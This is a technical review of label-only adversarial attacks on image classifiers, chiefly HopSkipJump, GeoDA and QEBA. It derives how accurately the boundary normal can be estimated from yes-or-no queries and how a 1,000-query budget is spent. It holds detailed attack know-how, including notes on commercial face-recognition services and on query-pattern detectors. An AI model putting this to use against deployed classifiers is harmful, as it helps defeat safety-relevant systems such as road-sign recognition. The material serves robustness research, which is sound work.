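# Gradient estimation in label-only adversarial attacks, and why distortion stalls under small query budgets

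## Attacking a classifier that returns only a label

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition neural network that might label a picture "tiger cat" and then, after a small and specific change to the pixel values, label it "bus". Researchers construct adversarial examples to measure how robust a classifier is, but an attacker could use them to defeat one, for instance by altering a stop sign so that a car's classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

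### What the attacker can observe

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access to a classifier, which determine the methods an attacker can use. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which is the direction of change in the image that raises a wrong label's score fastest. With score-based access, the attacker submits images and receives the probability the model assigns to each class. The attacker cannot compute the gradient directly, but can still tell from the probabilities whether a small change to the image helped. With decision-based access, the attacker receives only the top label. Most small changes to an ordinary photograph do not change that label, so most queries near the photograph reveal almost nothing. This section covers decision-based attacks, also called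 hard-label or label-only attacks.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, while a targeted attack must change it to a class the attacker chose beforehand.

Some notation is necessary. An image $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $D = 150{,}528$. The original image is $x_o$. For any other image $x$, let $\phi(x) = 1$ if $x$ is adversarial, meaning that its label meets the attacker's goal, and $\phi(x) = -1$ if it does not. One query buys one value of $\phi$. The attacker's task is then

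$$\min_x \; \|x - x_o\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \phi(x) = 1,$$

that is, to find the closest image with a different label. The $\ell_2$ norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance in $D$ dimensions. No practical attack solves this problem exactly for a deep network.

A decision-based attack starts from an image that is already adversarial, however different it looks from the original, and tries to bring it closer to the original. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, contrasts this with a score-based attack, which starts from a correctly classified image and tries to change its label within a fixed distance.

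### Distortion and the query budget

Progress is therefore a matter of distance. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, define the distortion after $k$ queries $q_1, \dots, q_k$ as the smallest distance among those queries that happened to be adversarial:

$$d(k, x_o) = \min_{j \le k,\; \phi(q_j) = 1} \|q_j - x_o\|_2 .$$

By this definition, distortion never rises, and it falls only when a query is both adversarial and closer than every earlier adversarial query. Every query counts, whatever its purpose. Earlier papers usually plotted distortion against the number of algorithm iterations instead. Maho and colleagues point out that such plots hide the long stretches of queries over which distortion doesn't improve. They average $d(k, x_o)$ over many images to compare attacks.

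A distortion of 10 on a 224 by 224 colour image changes every coordinate by about 6.6 grey levels out of 255 (own calculation, assuming the change is spread evenly). Papers do not all use the same unit. Brendel and colleagues report squared distance divided by the number of coordinates $D$, so for a single image one must multiply by $D$ and take the square root before comparing.

The number of queries matters because commercial image-recognition services charge for access and limit it. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. They added that an operator can treat a burst of very similar images as fraud and block the sender. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) describes defences of this type that already existed for watermark detectors. The detector records past queries and raises an alarm when too many fall close to the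 boundary where its answer changes.

Which of these constraints matters most depends on the query budget. According to Maho and colleagues, the early Boundary Attack needed around one million queries for a single image, and later attacks needed tens of thousands, then a few thousand. They found no decision-based paper with results below one thousand queries on ImageNet, the standard collection of large photographs. At 1,800 requests per minute, a million queries take more than nine hours and a thousand take about half a minute (own calculation). For a small budget, price and suspicion are likely to matter more than the rate limit.

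### Boundary points and binary search

The label depends on a continuous quantity that the attacker cannot observe. In an untargeted attack, this quantity is $S(x)$, the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the original class. $\phi(x)$ is the sign of $S(x)$, and the decision boundary is the surface where $S(x) = 0$. A boundary point $x_b$ is an image almost exactly on that surface.

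Finding a point near the boundary takes few queries. The attacker takes any adversarial image $y$ and searches the straight line from $x_o$ to $y$. The label is correct at one end and wrong at the other, so it must change somewhere between. A query at the midpoint shows which half contains a change, and the attacker keeps that half and repeats. Each query halves the interval regardless of the number of pixels, so ten queries reduce it to about a thousandth of its original length. The adversarial end of the last interval serves as $x_b$. It is closer to $x_o$ than $y$ was, so the search usually lowers the distortion as well.

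The first $y$ is also easy to obtain. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw random pixel values until the classifier returns a label other than the original, while Maho and colleagues add noise to the original image. For a targeted attack, any picture from the target class works.

Binary search finds the boundary along the direction from $x_o$ to $y$, but it cannot choose a good direction. In most directions, the boundary is far from $x_o$.

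### Why the boundary normal helps

The boundary normal $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at $x_b$, and it has the same direction as the gradient of $S$ there. If the boundary were flat, knowing $n$ would be enough to find the smallest adversarial perturbation. *GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) bases its attack on this simplification.

On a flat boundary, a displacement $v$ carries $x_o$ to the boundary exactly when $n \cdot v = n \cdot (x_b - x_o)$. Since $n$ has length 1, $n \cdot v$ cannot exceed the length of $v$, so the shortest displacement that reaches the boundary has length $n \cdot (x_b - x_o)$ and points along $n$. If $d$ is the distance from $x_o$ to $x_b$ and $\psi$ is the angle between the line joining them and the normal, this length is $d\cos\psi$. Replacing $x_b$ with the closest boundary point therefore lowers the distortion by a fraction $1 - \cos\psi$. The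 distortion halves when $\psi$ is 60 degrees and stays the same when $\psi$ is zero, because $x_b$ is then already the closest point.

In high dimensions the possible gain is very large. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one in $D$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 1/388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. A search along a random direction would therefore meet a flat boundary at several hundred times the shortest distance (own calculation, assuming the boundary is flat everywhere and ignoring the limits on pixel values). This fits Brendel and colleagues' remark that a naive line search in a random direction gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary attacks.

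The normal remains useful when the boundary is curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, note that the smallest perturbation always meets the boundary at a right angle. Chen and colleagues therefore use $\cos\psi$ to track convergence, because it reaches 1 only at a stationary point, where no small movement along the boundary reduces the distortion to first order. Such a point may still be only a local optimum, with a closer adversarial image elsewhere.

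### How flat the boundary is

The argument depends on the boundary being flat. In 2017 Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature for two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there, which describe how sharply the surface bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The large majority were close to zero, but a few directions were clearly curved, with a bias towards negative values.

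However, the boundary is flat mostly in directions that are of little use to an attacker. The curved directions were largely the same from one image to another, and the networks were much more sensitive to noise along them. When Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of these shared directions into a subspace, adversarial perturbations had 0.60 to 0.64 of their length inside it, compared with 0.25 for random noise.

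*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with more recent measurements on larger CIFAR-10 networks, taken at boundary points near 50 test images. The boundary curved notably more within subspaces of adversarial directions than within random subspaces, and it curved more next to adversarial images than between two ordinary test images. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples, made the boundary flatter.

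Paiton and colleagues also dispute the curvature formulas in earlier work. One objection is that a projection omits a necessary normalisation of the gradient, and the same expression appears in the 2017 paper. This may be only a slip of notation, but it leaves the exact size of the 2017 values in doubt. Other evidence also supports the qualitative pattern. Neither study measured curvature on ImageNet classifiers, on which most of the attacks are compared.

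One good estimate of the normal is not enough for an attacker. Rahmati and colleagues state that even with unlimited queries, the estimated direction would not line up completely with the smallest perturbation, because the boundary's curvature is small but not zero. The attack has to move to a closer boundary point and estimate again.

### The three-step loop

Maho and colleagues describe the main engine of decision-based attacks as a repetition of three steps:

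1. Reach the boundary, by binary search between the original image and the current adversarial one.
2. Estimate the normal, by submitting many slightly perturbed copies of the boundary point and combining the answers into one direction.
3. Update the adversarial example with the help of that direction, and begin again.

HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA, all from 2020, follow this pattern but use the direction differently. GeoDA searches outward from the original image along the estimated normal until the label changes, whereas HopSkipJump steps from the boundary point into the adversarial region and then moves back towards the original.

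An estimation batch is the group of queries used for one gradient estimate. Every query in it lies within a small distance $\delta$ of $x_b$, so even an adversarial query can be at most $\delta$ closer to $x_o$ than $x_b$ is. Distortion therefore stays almost constant until the batch is complete, forming an estimation plateau.

The estimated normal is a gradient surrogate, which stands in for a gradient that the attacker cannot compute. A surrogate model, by contrast, is a second classifier that the attacker controls completely. The attacker can compute true gradients on it, construct an adversarial example there, and hope that the example also deceives the target. Zheng and colleagues class such attacks as transfer-based. In their pure form, these attacks need no queries to the target while the attacker constructs the example. The attacker can use one surrogate model for many images. A gradient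 surrogate describes the target itself, but only near one boundary point, and the attacker replaces it after each update. The attacker can also use both, since Rahmati and colleagues allow a gradient from another model to guide the estimate.

### Precedents in watermarking, and the Boundary Attack

Most of these ideas are older than deep learning. A digital watermark is an invisible pattern in an image, often used to protect copyright, and a watermark detector outputs whether the pattern is present. Removing the watermark with as little damage to the image as possible, using only the detector's output, is the same minimisation problem that a decision-based attacker faces. Quiring and colleagues compared the two problems in 2017 and observed that the two research communities had developed similar attacks and defences without noticing the overlap.

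According to Maho and colleagues, the watermarking literature from 1997 onwards already described how to find the boundary by binary search, estimate the gradient at a boundary point, and search in fewer dimensions. They consider HopSkipJump very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack of 2006. Quiring and colleagues report that the 2006 attack guarantees the optimal solution when the boundary is convex and gives suitable results on some other boundaries. A 2007 watermarking attack used random directions instead of estimating the gradient.

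The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the first decision-based attack to work on deep networks and large natural images, also does not estimate the gradient. It is a random walk along the boundary. At each step the attacker draws a random perturbation, scales it to a fraction of the current distance from the original image, and adjusts the result to keep that distance unchanged. If the new image is still adversarial, the attacker moves it slightly towards the original and queries again. If the moved image is also adversarial, it replaces the current example. Otherwise the attacker keeps the current example.

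The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the walk. Where the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways moves should remain adversarial. If the share is much lower, the step is too long for the local geometry and the attacker shortens it. If the share is near or above half, the attacker can lengthen it. The attacker adjusts the step towards the original according to that step's own success rate, and the attack has converged when this step approaches zero.

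The walk retains nothing from rejected moves except their effect on these success rates. Chen and colleagues identified this as a source of its inefficiency, since a rejected move still shows which side of the boundary a point is on. HopSkipJump uses that information to estimate the boundary's normal.

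## Estimating the boundary normal from yes-or-no answers

HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA estimate the boundary normal in essentially the same way. The attacker adds random perturbations to the boundary point $x_b$, gives each perturbation a sign that depends on the label it produced, and averages the signed perturbations. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that an average over random samples replaces an exact calculation.

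### The procedure

An estimation batch of $B$ queries has four steps:

1. Draw $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$, each a vector of length 1 in the $D$ dimensions of the image.
2. For each direction, query the image $x_b + \delta u_i$, where $\delta$ is a small step.
3. Keep $u_i$ if that image is adversarial and reverse it if not. This is the same as multiplying $u_i$ by the answer $\phi$, which is $+1$ or $-1$.
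4. Average the $B$ results and scale the average to length 1.

Before scaling, the average is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \phi(x_b + \delta u_i)\, u_i .$$

Chen and colleagues took the idea from zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from the values of a function. An attacker who sees those values can give more weight to the directions in which the score changes most, but one who sees only labels must weight every direction $+1$ or $-1$. A direction that barely crosses the boundary therefore counts as much as one that points straight across it.

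A two-dimensional example shows why the average points along the normal. Suppose the boundary is a horizontal line through $x_b$ with the adversarial side above it, so the normal is $(0, 1)$. The attacker draws four directions: $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(-0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.96, -0.28)$ and $(-0.28, -0.96)$. The first two point upwards and give adversarial images, so the attacker keeps them. The other two point downwards and do not give adversarial images, so the attacker reverses them to $(-0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.28, 0.96)$. The average of the resulting four directions is $(-0.22, 0.66)$, which is 18 degrees from the true normal (own example).

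After the reversals, every direction points into the upper half of the plane. The vertical parts are all positive and add up, while the horizontal parts point left about as often as right and tend to cancel. As the number of directions grows, the average approaches $(0, 0.64)$. In $D$ dimensions, the parts still add up along only one axis and tend to cancel along the other $D - 1$. For a photograph, what remains on those other axes together is far larger than the part along the normal.

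### How accurate the estimate is

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) derived a formula for the accuracy in *PopSkipJump*, which adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers are partly random. The version given here is for a classifier without randomness, and it assumes that the boundary is flat and that $x_b$ lies exactly on it.

Choose axes so that the first one is the normal. Instead of directions of length 1, draw lists $z_i$ of $D$ independent standard normal values, as GeoDA does. In high dimensions this makes almost no difference, since all such lists have nearly the same length. Along the normal, each query contributes the absolute value of a standard normal number, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ on average. Along any other axis the label is unrelated to $z_i$, so the average of $B$ contributions is noise with mean zero and variance $1/B$. The $D - 1$ noisy axes together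 have a squared length of about $(D-1)/B$. The cosine between the estimate and the true normal is the part along the normal divided by the total length:

$$\cos(\hat g, n) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + (D-1)/B}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi D/(2B)}} .$$

When $B$ is much smaller than $D$, this simplifies to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\cdot\sqrt{B/D}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the cosine converges to the general formula when $B$ and $D$ both grow in a fixed ratio. Solving the general formula for $B$ shows that a cosine of $C$ requires about $\tfrac{\pi}{2} D \cdot C^2/(1 - C^2)$ queries.

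For a 224 by 224 colour image, with $D = 150{,}528$, the formula gives these values (own calculation, assuming a flat boundary and a point exactly on it):

| Queries in the batch | Expected cosine | Angle to the true normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 88.8° |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 86.3° |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 78.4° |
| 79,000 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 26° |

A batch of 100 therefore produces a direction almost at right angles to the one the attacker wants. The cosine varies little between batches, and about 95% of batches of 100 should fall between 0.017 and 0.024 (own calculation under the same assumptions). The estimate is much more accurate for smaller images. On a CIFAR-10 image, with $D = 3{,}072$, 100 queries give a cosine of 0.14, and about 1,600 are enough for 0.5.

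*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) obtains the same figure for small batches by assuming instead that the $B$ directions are exactly perpendicular to one another (Theorem 1). In the full pixel space, as the step size approaches zero, the expected cosine is then $c\sqrt{B/D}$, where $c$ lies between $2/\pi$ and 1 and approaches $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for large images. This formula also gives about 0.02 for 100 queries at this image size.

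In practice, the attack draws its directions at random without making them perpendicular. This hardly matters for 100 queries, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. It does matter for large batches, because perpendicular directions avoid redundant measurements. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 59,000 perpendicular directions, compared with about 79,000 random ones (own calculation).

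Rahmati and colleagues measure accuracy by the error in the average itself. Let $\mu$ be the value that the average would reach with unlimited queries, and $\bar\mu_N$ the average after $N$. Their Lemma 2 states that, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$,

$$\|\bar\mu_N - \mu\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(R)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_{\max}\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}} ,$$

where $R$ is the covariance matrix of the signed samples, $\mathrm{Tr}(R)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. Both terms fall as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. The bound holds for any finite $N$, which is an advantage over results that hold only in the limit.

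The bound is still too large to show whether a small batch gives a good direction. $\mathrm{Tr}(R)$ is about $D$, so for $N = 100$ and a 224 by 224 image the first term alone is about 39, almost 50 times the length of $\mu$, which is 0.80 (own calculation for standard normal samples). The cosine formula does measure the quality of the direction, and it gives a small but positive value.

### Curvature within the step

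Everything so far assumes a flat boundary. Chen and colleagues name three sources of error in the estimate in practice: the boundary may curve within the distance $\delta$, the starting point may lie slightly off the boundary, and the batch is finite.

Their Theorem 2 deals with curvature. Let $L$ be an upper limit on how quickly the gradient of the score difference $S$ changes from place to place. At a boundary point $S$ is zero, so after a step $\delta u$ it equals $\delta\,\nabla S \cdot u$ plus a curvature term of at most $L\delta^2/2$. If $\nabla S \cdot u$ is larger than $L\delta/2$ in absolute value, the curvature term cannot change the sign, and the label is the same as on a flat boundary. The only directions at risk lie in a thin band around the equator of the sphere, almost parallel to the boundary. The band narrows as $\delta$ shrinks. By bounding the harm that wrong labels in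 this band could do, Chen and colleagues obtain

$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g], \nabla S\big) \ge 1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 D^2}{8\|\nabla S\|^2} .$$

The right-hand side goes to 1 as $\delta$ goes to zero, so the estimate has no bias in the limit. A single batch can still have a cosine of 0.02, because $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$ is the average over infinitely many batches and any one batch can be very noisy.

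The bound contains the product $\delta D$, so it stays useful only if $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/D$. HopSkipJump therefore sets $\delta = \tilde d/D$, where $\tilde d$ is the distance from the original image to the adversarial image where the latest binary search began. With $\tilde d = 10$ on a 224 by 224 image, $\delta$ is less than 0.0001.

This is probably stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues' QEBA bound (Theorem 1) also covers curved boundaries and guarantees at least a fraction $2(1 - w^2)^{(D-1)/2} - 1$ of the flat-boundary cosine, with $w = L\delta/(2\|\nabla S\|)$. This fraction stays positive up to $w \approx 1.18/\sqrt{D}$, whereas the bound in Theorem 2 reaches zero at $w \approx 0.47/D$. At this image size, the QEBA bound therefore stays positive for steps almost a thousand times longer (own calculation).

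Experiments from 2021 support the same conclusion. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, with steps ranging from the original $\tilde d/D$ up to $\tilde d$, and loosened the binary search in proportion. The choice of step had little effect on the attack's performance. For their own attack they chose $\delta = \sqrt{D}\,\tilde d/100$, which on CIFAR-10 is about half the distance to the original image and 1,700 times HopSkipJump's value.

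A likely explanation is that $L$ describes the most sharply curved direction, while most random steps go in much flatter directions. Curvature measurements by Fawzi and colleagues and by Paiton and colleagues are consistent with this.

One earlier result is harder to reconcile with the others. In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared the estimate with the true gradient of a CIFAR-10 network at five step sizes, ranging from 0.01 to 100 times their recommended value. The recommended step gave the highest average cosine. If the search threshold was the usual one, that step was ten times $\tilde d/D$ in this test. However, the test did not measure the final distortion, and they appear to have left the precision of the binary search unchanged. A longer step may well make the estimate somewhat less accurate without making the final adversarial example noticeably worse.

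### A point slightly off the boundary

Binary search always leaves a small gap $h$ between $x_b$ and the boundary. The estimate is sensitive to this gap because a random step of length $\delta$ runs almost parallel to the boundary and moves only about $\delta/\sqrt{D}$ along the normal. If $h$ is much larger than $\delta/\sqrt{D}$, none of the steps crosses the boundary. Every answer is then $+1$, and the attacker learns nothing from averaging the $B$ random directions.

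Rahmati and colleagues showed this on an ImageNet classifier in 2020 by querying it 1,000 times around one boundary point with random steps of different sizes. Every query was adversarial when the steps were very small, because the point was not exactly on the boundary, and also when they were very large, because heavy noise changes the label by itself. They chose a size in between at which about half of the answers are adversarial, which the attacker can check from the labels alone.

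By the same derivation as before, the estimate's component along the normal shrinks by a factor of $e^{-r^2/2}$, where $r = h\sqrt{D}/\delta$ is the gap divided by the typical movement along the normal. The appendix of *PopSkipJump* implies this form, but the equation in the main text multiplies two quantities where it should divide them. In a small batch, a gap of one typical movement reduces the cosine to 61% of its value with no gap, and a gap of two reduces it to 14%.

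Chen and colleagues recover part of this loss by subtracting the mean label $\bar\phi$ from every answer:

$$\hat g' = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \big(\phi(x_b + \delta u_i) - \bar\phi\big)\, u_i .$$

Suppose 95 of 100 answers are adversarial. The mean label is then 0.9, and subtracting it gives each of the 95 common answers a weight of 0.1 and each of the 5 rare ones a weight of $-1.9$. The rare answers are the informative ones because they come from the few steps that crossed the boundary. Without the subtraction, the estimate would also include 0.9 times the average of the 100 random directions, which is noise.

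According to Theorem 3, the subtraction reduces the variance when the mean label is at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{B}$ in magnitude, roughly a 55-to-45 split for a batch of 100. If $m$ is the expected label, the subtraction multiplies the variance by about $1 - m^2$, which leaves 19% of it in the example above (own calculation for labels of $\pm 1$ and a large batch). The theorem's printed formula gives a reduction about four times as large, which would make the variance negative here. The proof appears to use the share of adversarial answers in place of the mean label.

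With the subtraction, a gap of one typical movement leaves 83% of the cosine instead of 61%, and a gap of two leaves 45% instead of 14% (own calculation under the same assumptions). In the 2019 test on CIFAR-10, the subtraction also helped most when the step size was badly chosen. It cannot help if all the answers are the same, because every weight is then zero.

### What the tight binary search costs

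Curvature and the gap pull in opposite directions. Curvature calls for a short step, and a short step leaves less room for error in the position of the boundary point. With $\delta = \tilde d/D$, the typical movement along the normal is $\tilde d/D^{3/2}$. The gap must be no larger than about this, so HopSkipJump continues its binary search until the interval has shrunk to a fraction

$$\theta = D^{-3/2}$$

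of its original length. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $\theta$ is about one part in 58 million. At one halving per query, the search takes $\log_2 D^{3/2} \approx 25.8$, or 26 queries, and the attacker repeats it before every estimate. A CIFAR-10 image needs 18.

The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the image size. However, the attacker must wait for each answer before choosing the next query, whereas they can send all the queries in an estimation batch at once.

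Some of this precision is probably unnecessary. The search measures its interval along the line to the original image, but accuracy depends on the perpendicular distance to the boundary, which is shorter by a factor of $\cos\psi$. This factor is often small early in an attack. If steps as long as $\tilde d$ worked on ImageNet as they did on the smaller images, a threshold of $1/\sqrt{D}$ would suffice and the search would take 9 queries instead of 26 (own calculation). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test ImageNet-sized images.

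A long search is also fragile when the classifier sometimes gives a wrong answer, because one error sends the search into the wrong half of the interval. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about three out of four 26-query searches contain at least one error (own calculation). The same error rate affects the averaging step much less, lowering a small cosine by only about 10%.

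In the 2021 experiments on MNIST, replacing 5% of the labels at random raised HopSkipJump's median distortion from 0.61 to 2.16. PopSkipJump's rose from 0.60 to 0.63. It replaces the binary search with one that models the noise, and it adjusts the size of each batch. Chen and colleagues had already encountered the problem when attacking a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the image. HopSkipJump became unstable, so they raised the binary search threshold to 0.01, which takes 7 queries to reach.

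Very short steps also cause a practical problem, because online services usually accept images with 8 bits per colour value, which limits each value to multiples of 1/255. Li and colleagues, who attacked two commercial face-recognition services in 2020, point out that rounding makes the submitted step differ from the one in the formula. They round the image themselves and use the rounded step in the average.

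This corrects the arithmetic, but it cannot recover steps that rounding has removed. At a distance of 10 with HopSkipJump's usual $\delta$, a typical step would change only about 5 of the 150,528 values after rounding (own calculation, assuming the boundary point's values are spread evenly between the permitted levels). An attacker facing such a service needs a longer step, even if Theorem 2 gives a shorter one.

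### Why a cosine of 0.02 can still help

Sampling variance takes by far the most queries to reduce. A few extra binary-search queries shrink the gap to the boundary, and a suitable step size keeps the effect of curvature low. Even with a point exactly on a flat boundary, 100 queries would give a cosine of only 0.02. When the batch is small compared with $D$, doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries. The other option is to lower $D$ by drawing the directions from a subspace, which helps only if the subspace contains enough of the normal.

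The estimate's cosine of 0.02 is still about eight times that of a typical random direction, which is 1/388, or 0.0026. For small batches, this ratio is $\sqrt{2B/\pi}$, regardless of image size (own calculation). A search outward from the original image along the estimate would meet a flat boundary at about 49 times the shortest distance, compared with 388 times along a typical random direction.

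A random direction points away from the adversarial region half the time, but on a flat boundary a 100-query estimate almost never does. The cosine between the estimate and the true normal averages 0.02 and varies by only about 0.0016, so it is practically never negative.

HopSkipJump also adds each new estimate to its existing perturbation. The estimates' components along the normal all have the same sign, while the errors from separate batches are independent and nearly perpendicular to one another. If the normal changes little between boundary points, the perturbation can therefore become much better aligned with the normal than any single estimate.

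## How a HopSkipJump run spends its queries

To lower the distortion after estimating the normal, the attacker has to move the adversarial image along the estimate and then search for the boundary again. Both steps use more queries. In HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries are enough for only about five such updates on a 224 by 224 colour image.

### One iteration

The attacker begins with any adversarial image $\tilde x$. In the version that Chen and colleagues give for $\ell_2$ distance, iteration $t$ (counting from 1) has three steps:

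1. Run a binary search between $x_o$ and $\tilde x$, down to the threshold $D^{-3/2}$. This gives the boundary point $x_b$, at a distance $d$ from the original.
2. Submit an estimation batch of $B_t = B_0\sqrt{t}$ queries (probes) around $x_b$ and compute the estimated normal $v$, scaled to length 1.
3. Move from $x_b$ along $v$ by a distance $\xi = d/\sqrt{t}$. If the image there is not adversarial, halve $\xi$ and try again until it is. This image is the new $\tilde x$.

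The next iteration starts with a binary search from the new $\tilde x$ back towards the original. After the last iteration, the attacker runs one more binary search so the attack ends at the boundary.

Chen and colleagues set $B_0 = 100$ in all their experiments and increase the batch size during the run to make the estimate less noisy. Meanwhile, the move in step 3 shrinks from the full distance to the original image in the first iteration to half the distance in the fourth and a tenth in the hundredth.

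The halving in step 3 always ends, because $x_b$ lies slightly inside the adversarial region and a short enough move stays there. On a flat boundary, the first attempt succeeds whenever the estimate points to the adversarial side, so step 3 usually takes one query. The attacker needs more halvings where the boundary bends back across its path.

Theory only partly supports the rule $\xi = d/\sqrt{t}$. Theorem 1 of the HopSkipJump paper shows that with moves of length $d\,t^{-q}$, $\cos\psi$, the alignment between the perturbation and the normal, approaches 1 for any $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1. The attack uses $q = 1/2$, which is just outside that range. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient.

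The experimental support is better. Chen and colleagues compared seven rules for the length of the move on a CIFAR-10 network, and $d/\sqrt{t}$ gave the best results for the number of queries used. Trying a grid of lengths at each iteration needed extra queries at the start but later converged about as fast. Moves of $d$ or $d/t$ were slightly slower, and moves of a fixed length did worst.

HopSkipJump also has a version for $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single value in the image. In this version, the attacker uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient estimate. The search threshold is stricter, at $D^{-2}$, so the search takes 35 queries instead of 26 on a 224 by 224 colour image (own calculation).

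### A budget of 1,000 queries

The following timeline, calculated for this report, is for $B_0 = 100$ and a 224 by 224 colour image. It assumes that the attacker already has a first adversarial image, that every search takes 26 queries, and that every move succeeds on the first attempt. The opening search takes queries 1 to 26.

| Iteration | Batch size | Queries in the batch | Query for the move | Search back to the boundary |
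|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 27–126 | 127 | 128–153 |
| 2 | 141 | 154–294 | 295 | 296–321 |
| 3 | 173 | 322–494 | 495 | 496–521 |
| 4 | 200 | 522–721 | 722 | 723–748 |
| 5 | 224 | 749–972 | 973 | 974–999 |

The attacker therefore updates the adversarial example five times and has one query left over. The gradient estimates take 838 queries (84% of the budget), the six searches take 156, and the moves take 5. A sixth update would need another 272 queries.

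Because the batches grow, updates become less frequent as the run continues. Under the same assumptions, 5,000 queries are enough for 16 updates. The 25,000-query limit in Chen and colleagues' main experiments allows 49 updates, the last of which uses a batch of 700 queries.

With $B_0 = 10$, the division is very different. The first batch has 10 queries and the seventeenth has 41. The attacker completes 17 updates by query 969 and uses the remaining 31 queries on an unfinished eighteenth batch. Estimates now take 515 queries and searches take 468, or 47% of the budget. In each of the first six iterations, the attacker uses more queries to find the boundary than to estimate its normal. These figures are again the reference's own arithmetic, on the same assumptions.

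Each of those 17 estimates is much noisier than an estimate from a larger batch, so the number of updates alone does not show which setting is better.

A run with smaller batches also takes longer, because more of its queries go to searches, which the attacker cannot send all at once. The run above requires 166 rounds of sending queries and waiting for answers with $B_0 = 100$, and about 500 with $B_0 = 10$ (own calculation). If the service answers slowly but accepts many images at a time, the run with larger batches finishes the same number of queries in about a third of the time.

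These counts depend on the search threshold, and published code does not always use the paper's value. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, an implementation in a Python library, stops the search at $0.01/\sqrt{D}$, which takes 16 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image. The shorter search makes a difference mainly when batches are small. With this threshold, the attacker completes 20 updates if $B_0 = 10$, but still only five if $B_0 = 100$ (own calculation).

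From the second iteration onwards, the same code also sets the probe length to a hundredth of the distance to the original image, about 1,500 times the value in the paper. According to a comment in the code, this rule comes from the original authors' program. Anyone who reproduces HopSkipJump from the paper's formulas alone may be running a somewhat different attack from the one in common use.

### Why the distortion stands still

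The probes in a batch lie so close to $x_b$ that their distortion is almost the same. If $x_b$ is at a distance of 10 from the original image, a typical probe of the paper's length is nearer to or farther from that image by only about 0.0000002 (own calculation).

The plateau comes from the randomness of the probe directions, so longer probes would not help. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the line between $x_b$ and the original image, so a long probe ends up farther from the original than $x_b$ is. If the probe is half as long as the distance from $x_b$ to the original, it ends up about 12% farther away than $x_b$ (own calculation).

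The move in step 3 also takes the image away from the original. If $r$ is the cosine between the estimate $v$ and the line from $x_o$ to $x_b$, the distance after a full move is

$$\|\tilde x - x_o\| = d\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{t} + \frac{2r}{\sqrt{t}}} .$$

The same factor appears in the proof of Theorem 1. If the estimate were exact, $r$ would equal $\cos\psi$, which is positive on a flat boundary, so even a perfect estimate would first increase the distance. With a batch of about 100, $r$ is close to zero, and the move increases the distance by about 41% in the first iteration, 10% in the fifth and 2% in the twenty-fifth (own calculation).

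The attacker accepts this loss because the move goes deeper into the adversarial region, which leaves more room to come back towards the original along a new line. On a flat boundary, and with $c$ as the cosine between the estimate and the true normal, the two effects combine to

$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}}{d} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{t}} \cdot \frac{\cos\psi}{\cos\psi + c/\sqrt{t}} .$$

The first factor is the increase from the move, and the second is the reduction from the search (own derivation, for a small $r$ and a move that succeeds on the first attempt).

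This formula gives a rough idea of what the five updates in the timeline achieve. If the run starts along a typical random direction, the boundary is 388 times as far away as its closest point. The five updates reduce this ratio to 61, 36, 27, 22 and 18 (own calculation, ignoring the limits on pixel values). Searching outward along a single 100-query estimate would give 49. Adding up several noisy estimates improves the alignment, but most of the improvement comes from the first update, and each later update takes longer.

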